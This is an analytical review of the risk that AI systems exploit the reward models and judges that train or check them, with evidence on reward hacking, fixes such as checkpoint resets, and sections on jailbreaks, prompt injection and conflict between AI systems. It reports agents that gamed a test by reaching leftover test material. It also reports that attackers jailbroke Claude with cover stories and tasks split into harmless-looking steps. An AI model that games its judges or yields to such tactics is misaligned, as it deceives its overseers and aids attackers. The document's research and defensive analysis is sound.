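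Developers may also overestimate how good a judge is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels exactly on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 cases.

### Which alignment methods are most exposed

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* ranks alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

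It gives the highest risk rating to reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, as in RLHF, and to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, for example by debating each other. For both methods, it rates the main system's ability as medium and its incentive as high, because training directly rewards whatever the helper approves.

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy human demonstrations, has medium ability, low incentive and low to medium risk. The system gains little by fooling anyone, but copying also limits it to roughly human performance. Imitative amplification, which tries to exceed that limit, has high ability, low incentive and medium risk. Auditing tools, which test a system or inspect its internal workings, have low ability, medium incentive and low to medium risk.

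In amplification, the helper is rated as having the greatest ability to exploit weaknesses in other systems but a low incentive to do so. The developer starts with a helper that imitates people, then has it split a hard question into easier ones and send them to copies of itself. The main system learns to imitate the combined result, and the process can repeat. The helper's goal is a correct answer, so it has a reason to avoid questions that would confuse its copies. The low incentive rating therefore depends on the original helper having learned the right goal. The helper also has a lot of information about what would confuse its copies, and one bad answer could spoil every answer that depends on it. The Go program KataGo is a partial test of amplification because its network also learned by imitating the results of its own search. The network kept a weakness that more search could not fully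 correct.

An auditing tool used once, at the end of training, looks safer than one that provides the training signal, because the system cannot learn by trial and error what the audit will miss. But a developer who has spent a lot of money on a system will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again. Suppose an audit misses a misaligned system 5% of the time, and the developer makes 20 independent attempts that all produce misaligned systems. The chance that at least one of them passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The developer has then selected a system for passing the audit, even though no system was rewarded for passing. The low to medium rating is reasonable for a single audit but too optimistic for one that developers repeat until a system passes.

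### Whether fresh human feedback repairs the judge

In the comments on the essay, a critic disputed the high rating for RLHF and argued that developers can collect new human feedback during training. If the main system starts exploiting the reward model, the exploits will appear among the answers that people review. People will mark them down, and the reward model will learn from this. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives. On this view, a less robust reward model needs more human feedback, and larger models seem to need less. People still have to recognise the exploits, but the critic regards that as a separate problem.

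Gleave accepted much of this but replied that the extra feedback could be prohibitively expensive. The cost might rise in proportion to the difficulty of the task if each correction taught the reward model a general lesson, but exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one. He saw no reason why this implicit adversarial training should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which has left other systems exploitable.

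Later research gives each side some support. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, with new feedback in each. In the first round, pushing the optimisation far enough made the true reward negative. By the fourth, the true reward stayed positive, and the reward model's scores were closer to it. This is what the critic would expect. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained however the researchers arranged the training. Their chatbot had only 410 million parameters, so the number of rounds a modern system would need is unknown.

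Gao and colleagues had made a rough prediction of such diminishing returns. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with new feedback before each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of

$$\beta d\log k.$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from 32 to 64. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

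The cost can rise much faster when developers collect all the feedback in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of the problem, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires four times the divergence and the fourth power of the number of comparisons. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula well, but some fitted a plain logarithm almost as well, and that would require only a million. Gains are expensive either way. However, the proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which answers will matter. The critic's argument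 depends on choosing them as training goes along, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

How quickly a model learns to exploit its judge matters as well as the amount of feedback. In Wang's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the small model trained for about 26 steps before the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. At 64 answers per step, that is about 1,700 answers. People could easily label that many, but the developer would have to collect the labels and update the judge every few dozen steps.

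These experiments also leave out human error, on which the critic's case depends. Wolf and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a large reward model in place of a human judge and treated its verdicts as correct by definition, so the main system could not fool it. Real people can be fooled, as in an early experiment where they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and it learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp it.

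The critic also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would hide the problem, not remove it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports his suspicion. As this kind of training moved chatbots further from their starting point, the quality of their answers rose and then fell, following the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

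### Whether a fooled judge makes a dangerous system

The critic's other objection is to the central claim of premise 6. A chatbot that exploits its reward model would usually just give worse answers. Its developer would notice, lose money and fix the problem. The experiments so far fit this description. The models learned to write convincing but wrong solutions or to refuse questions they could answer, and nobody reported that they had acquired harmful aims.

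Gleave was mainly concerned that damage done early in training might last. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, part of the system may come to work against its developers. When they discover the behaviour and penalise it, training might remove that part or make it better at avoiding detection. Wolf and colleagues found that models which had exploited an early reward model were hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Much of the difficulty arose because long training had left the models with too little variety in their answers, which is a simpler cause than a hidden goal.

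He also expected the risk to grow with the amount of reinforcement learning. Current RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a model has already learned from text, which takes relatively little training. To become much better than people at a task, a system may have to learn new abilities, which would take far more training and give it more chances to exploit its helpers. A commenter replied that predicting human writing well might itself require superhuman ability, in which case a little RLHF might still be enough.

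The evidence strongly supports premise 6's claim that ordinary training can exploit a helper, but only weakly supports the step from there to a dangerous system. Yue and Vance's result makes that step somewhat more plausible because a dozen consistent mistakes changed the model's behaviour on a whole category of questions without affecting the usual measures. But a model that refuses to name a capital is far from working against its developers. Gleave himself thought that fairly basic methods, such as an improved RLHF, might be good enough, though he wanted a larger safety margin.

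### Designs that tolerate exploitable helpers

Gleave doubts that anyone will make AI systems that train or check other AI systems fully robust, so he is most interested in methods that still work when the training or checking system has flaws. He compares this to computer security, where engineers fix vulnerabilities in programs but also limit what each program can do, so that a single vulnerability causes less damage.

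#### Isolation

If a developer uses a helper only for checking, the main system should not be able to query it, and the developer should not train on its results. Otherwise the main system can learn to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes AI agents that repeatedly revised their own instructions and scored 47 out of 47 on a test of contract analysis. The same instructions scored 68.1% without tools or access to leftover test material. The cheating was discovered because the test happened to include a case that nobody could pass honestly, and the agents passed it.

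A helper that supplies the training signal can be only partly isolated from the main system, because every score gives the main system some information about the helper. In that case, Gleave would try to avoid creating pressure on the main system to exploit the helper.

#### Independent checks

A developer can use several helpers and investigate whenever one of them objects. If three checks each missed 10% of problems independently, all three would miss only one problem in 1,000. But helpers often share weaknesses. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when one judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Training with a majority vote of five judges still made two models refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that averaging the reward models from successive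 rounds worked little better than using the latest one, though the benefit grew with larger reward models.

A behavioural test and an inspection of the network's internal workings should be more independent of each other than two checks of the same kind. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a version of this combination for training. One model learns to exploit the reward model, and an auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor reduces the reward when it detects an exploit. This makes the reward model harder to exploit, but the main system then trains against the auditor as well, so it can gain reward by exploiting the auditor's mistakes.

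Developers can train models for some tasks without a judge. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when those attempts disagreed. This worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and the model still gave about nine in ten of the capital cities it knew. The method teaches a model to act on its own confidence, but it cannot correct errors that the model makes consistently.

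#### Limited optimisation

Developers can also stop before the main system has moved far enough to exploit the helper badly. In the worked example, choosing the best of 16 answers achieves 79% of the greatest possible true reward, and the reward model's errors have done little harm by then. Best-of-$n$ sampling from a model that imitates people is therefore a fairly safe way to improve on it, though writing many answers for every request takes a lot of compute. More commonly, developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the KL divergence grows. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early, with no further benefit for true reward.

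A developer has to know where true reward peaks to stop at the right point. They can't tell this from the helper's score, so they need some reliable measurements from people or from actual outcomes. The divergence is also an average, so it can stay small even if a system behaves very differently in rare situations. A change that affects one request in a million hardly moves the average, but it could matter a lot if that request concerned the system's own safeguards. Limiting the optimisation also limits how much the system can improve, so competitive pressure will push developers to go further.

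#### Resets to earlier checkpoints

Gleave's most specific proposal is to undo training that relied on a faulty helper:

1. Save a copy of the main system, called a checkpoint.
2. Train the main system on the current reward model.
3. Have people review its answers, and use their feedback to improve the reward model.
4. Return the main system to the checkpoint and train it again with the improved reward model.
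5. Move on to a new checkpoint only when people approve of the result.

The reward model can now fail the first time the main system finds an exploit, as long as it does not reward the same exploit again, because the developer discards the version of the main system that learned it. Comparing the versions of the main system trained before and after the reward model was repaired can also reveal exploits that people missed, since the two should behave differently wherever the old reward model was wrong.

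Wolf and colleagues tested a simpler version, returning the chatbot to its starting point before every round. This was the most reliable method they tried, especially when they trained each new reward model on all the feedback collected so far. When they continued from the latest chatbot instead, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting again each time uses more computing and limits how far the chatbot can improve. Gleave's version would keep more progress by moving the checkpoint forward, but he expected it to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF. He suggested using the amount of extra feedback to measure how much weak robustness matters.

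Resets do not help if people fail to recognise an exploit and approve it, because the developer then saves it in the next checkpoint. This becomes more likely as the main system's work gets harder for people to judge. Scalable oversight could help them judge it, but it uses AI assistants that the main system might also learn to exploit.

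## Misuse, hijacked systems and conflict

Training can exploit a helper system without anyone intending it, but Premise 6 also covers deliberate attacks from outside, which could contribute to catastrophe. People could jailbreak a capable model to get dangerous help, or take over an agent that has access to money, data or machinery. Hostile states and misaligned AI systems could trick the well-intentioned AI systems that are supposed to restrain them. Criminals and spies have already misused models, but conflict between advanced AI systems is still speculative.

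### Dangerous help from a capable model

In 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns in which attackers got its Claude models to carry out much of the attack. In one, an extortionist gave the model a cover story and instructions on how to operate. The model scanned thousands of corporate remote-access points, broke into networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

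The other, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, was an espionage campaign by a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The spies told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the operation into steps that each looked harmless. Claude did most of the work against about 30 organisations with little human direction, and the spies got into a few of them. Cover stories like this can work because companies hire people to break into their own systems, and those people make the same requests as criminals.

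These campaigns caused real harm but were far from catastrophic. Misuse can become catastrophic only if the model supplies something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere, the jailbreak covers every step where the attacker needs help, and the attacker has the will and means to do the rest.

Some groups appear willing to use AI to carry out attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so that they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. But a group willing to use such weapons still needs materials, equipment and people who can handle them.

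A limited jailbreak may not help with every step of a plan either. If it had an independent 75% chance of working on each of ten essential requests, it would work on all ten only about 6% of the time. The attacker could improve those odds by rewording failed requests or finding the missing steps elsewhere.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led to a leading model being taken off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

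On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

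Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

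The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but there is a reasonable case for caution. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Three days after release, the government knew of one way past those safeguards and could not rule out that someone would find a worse one. It could lift a suspension later, but it could not undo a cyberattack. Much of the reassurance also came from the company selling the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing.

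Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique gave attackers almost nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what other techniques might have given them, which would worry a cautious government. But that worry applies to every capable model, and few had been tested as much as Fable 5. According to Anthropic, government researchers who examined both the original and the improved safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Suspending the model also harmed security, because defenders use such models to find and repair vulnerabilities.

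To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and that OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. A vulnerability can therefore burden developers and users even if nobody uses it to cause harm.

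### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework considers what ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, a standard system for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. The Forum invited comments until 21 December.

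Anthropic had published an earlier draft with similar factors. The draft adds the scores to place a jailbreak on one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula has missed something, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools is rated informational, however easy it is to use.

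Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but it would now count as informational because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were right, that technique would be at or near the bottom of the scale.

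Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide which repairs are most urgent, but it does not measure the total danger. Suppose a poorly protected model can now find vulnerabilities that previously only one well-protected model could find. A jailbreak of the well-protected model then rates as less serious, although attackers have become more dangerous.

### Why one weak model can undo strong safeguards

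Someone who wants dangerous help can choose which model to attack. FAR AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. Let $c_m$ be the cost of jailbreaking model $m$, $q_m$ its skill at the harmful task, and $h$ the skill the attacker needs. The attacker's lowest cost is

$$C(h)=\min_{m:\,q_m\ge h} c_m.$$

If Grok 4.5 can do the task, the attacker pays only the $58 that FAR AI estimated, and better safeguards on Fable 5 make no difference. Such safeguards matter only for tasks that weakly protected models cannot do, and there will be fewer of these tasks as those models improve. Strong safeguards still give defenders time to repair software or prepare in other ways. An attacker who has to try several models also gives the models' developers more chances to notice.

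Better reporting would help the weaker developers catch up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but their confidentiality agreements can leave researchers unsure whether they may warn other companies with the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would rate each jailbreak, alert every affected developer and allow publication once the weakness is fixed. An organisation at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities in this way since 1988.

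Releasing a model's weights makes the problem permanent. Attackers can run the model on their own computers, leave out the filters and retrain it not to refuse. The developer cannot suspend their accounts or see what they are doing. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer and bring it back with a new classifier, but nobody can do that to a model people have already downloaded. Jailbreaking such a model takes no more effort than retraining it, and no later repair can make it harder.

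A released model is dangerous only if it is capable enough, and defenders can use it too. But the gap between released models and the best closed ones may soon close. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, is known for releasing its models' weights.

### Hijacked agents

An agent without any expert knowledge can still be dangerous if it has access to something valuable. Kumari explains that an attacker who tricks a basic chatbot may get only harmful text, while a tricked agent might expose customer records or run commands on a company's systems. The weakest-model problem is less severe here because an attacker targeting a particular company's agent has to trick the model that company chose. A company that chooses a robust model therefore protects itself even if others do not.

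That choice matters a great deal. Gray Swan publishes independent test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection diverted Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These test results do not measure how often criminals succeed or how much their victims lose.

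For a single hijacked agent to cause a catastrophe, it must have authority over something whose misuse would do enormous and lasting damage, such as a power grid, and other controls must also fail. Many agents with less authority could also cause a catastrophe if they failed at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 companies let copies of one agent make payments, and a planted message has a 2.3% chance of working on each copy. If the chances are independent, about 23 companies will lose money, with little effect on the economy. But copies of a model share its weaknesses. In the extreme case, there might be a 2.3% chance that the message works on all 1,000 and a 97.7% chance that it works on none. The average number of victims is still 23, but the worst outcome is much more serious.

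Companies can reduce this danger without making the model more robust. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to assume that attackers may manipulate a model and to restrict its access to sensitive data. Companies can also require a person to approve important actions. These limits make agents slower and less useful, so companies may relax them after months without a serious mistake, even if nobody attacked the agents in that time.

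### Conflict between exploitable systems

Gleave's 2023 essay also speculates about what might happen if advanced AI systems never become robust. In this scenario, a highly capable AI system is aligned with people's best interests, but others can still trick it. The attackers might be states with their own AI systems, or a misaligned AI that is already deployed.

If technical defences fail, states might rely on deterrence. Suppose an attack is worth $g$ to the attacker, retaliation would cost the attacker $L$, and the victim has a probability $p$ of working out who was responsible. A rational attacker holds back when

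$$pL>g.$$

Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of harm to an attacker. If the victim can identify the attacker 90% of the time, the threat deters any attack worth less than 90 units to the attacker, but at 10% it deters only attacks worth less than 10. Gleave thinks states would then mostly limit themselves to spying, which is less likely to provoke a response, or to narrow sabotage such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

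He considers this kind of balance unstable. Only a few known states have nuclear weapons, and victims can usually tell where a missile came from. Many more groups can carry out cyberattacks, which are hard to trace, so a country might retaliate against the wrong opponent. Exploitable AI could add to that risk, since an attacker might also fool the system that investigates the attack.

Most AI systems and their owners would lose from a conflict, so they might agree not to attack one another. Gleave suggests that AI systems could go further than human signatories by modifying themselves so that they are provably unable to attack other members. The other members would need a way to verify the change, and it would have to withstand deception, because a system that sincerely promised not to attack might still be tricked into doing so. Researchers cannot yet prove that a large model will behave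 well in all circumstances, so a workable agreement might require much of the robustness that this scenario assumes nobody has achieved.

Alternatively, one AI system might gain such a large lead that it can defend itself against all the others. Gleave warns that this would concentrate power dangerously, though it might be better than constant conflict. Countries could also build a single system together and have it balance their interests. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under permanent United Nations control, but it was never adopted.

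However, KataGo lost to an adversary that loses to beginners, which is a reason to doubt that a lead in ability would be enough to protect a dominant system from its rivals. Such a system might have to prevent rivals from studying it or limit their access to computing.

If deterrence, agreement and dominance all fail, Gleave expects a bad outcome, because conflict usually destroys more than anyone gains. He also acknowledges that AI systems might mainly trick one another out of resources, which would be less destructive than war. No existing system is capable enough to test these predictions.

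### Why exploitation may stop short of catastrophe

Gleave does not expect an adversarial failure to cause a catastrophe by itself, and there are good reasons for that view. Making a system fail is easier than making it do something useful to an attacker. Even when it does what the attacker wants, its work may be poor. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the spies had to check its results. For this reason, a jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's draft scale if an expert has to sort the few useful answers from the bad ones.

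Attackers may also have to get past several safeguards and then avoid detection long enough to do serious harm. Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A jailbreak that works for an hour might help someone write malware, but a long campaign gives the company more chances to notice and respond.

These protections are stronger in some fields than in others. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still has to make it, which takes skill, equipment and time. A cyberattack needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so a lack of resources is less of a barrier in cybersecurity. It is also less of a barrier for states, which may already have the laboratories, experts and money that small groups lack.
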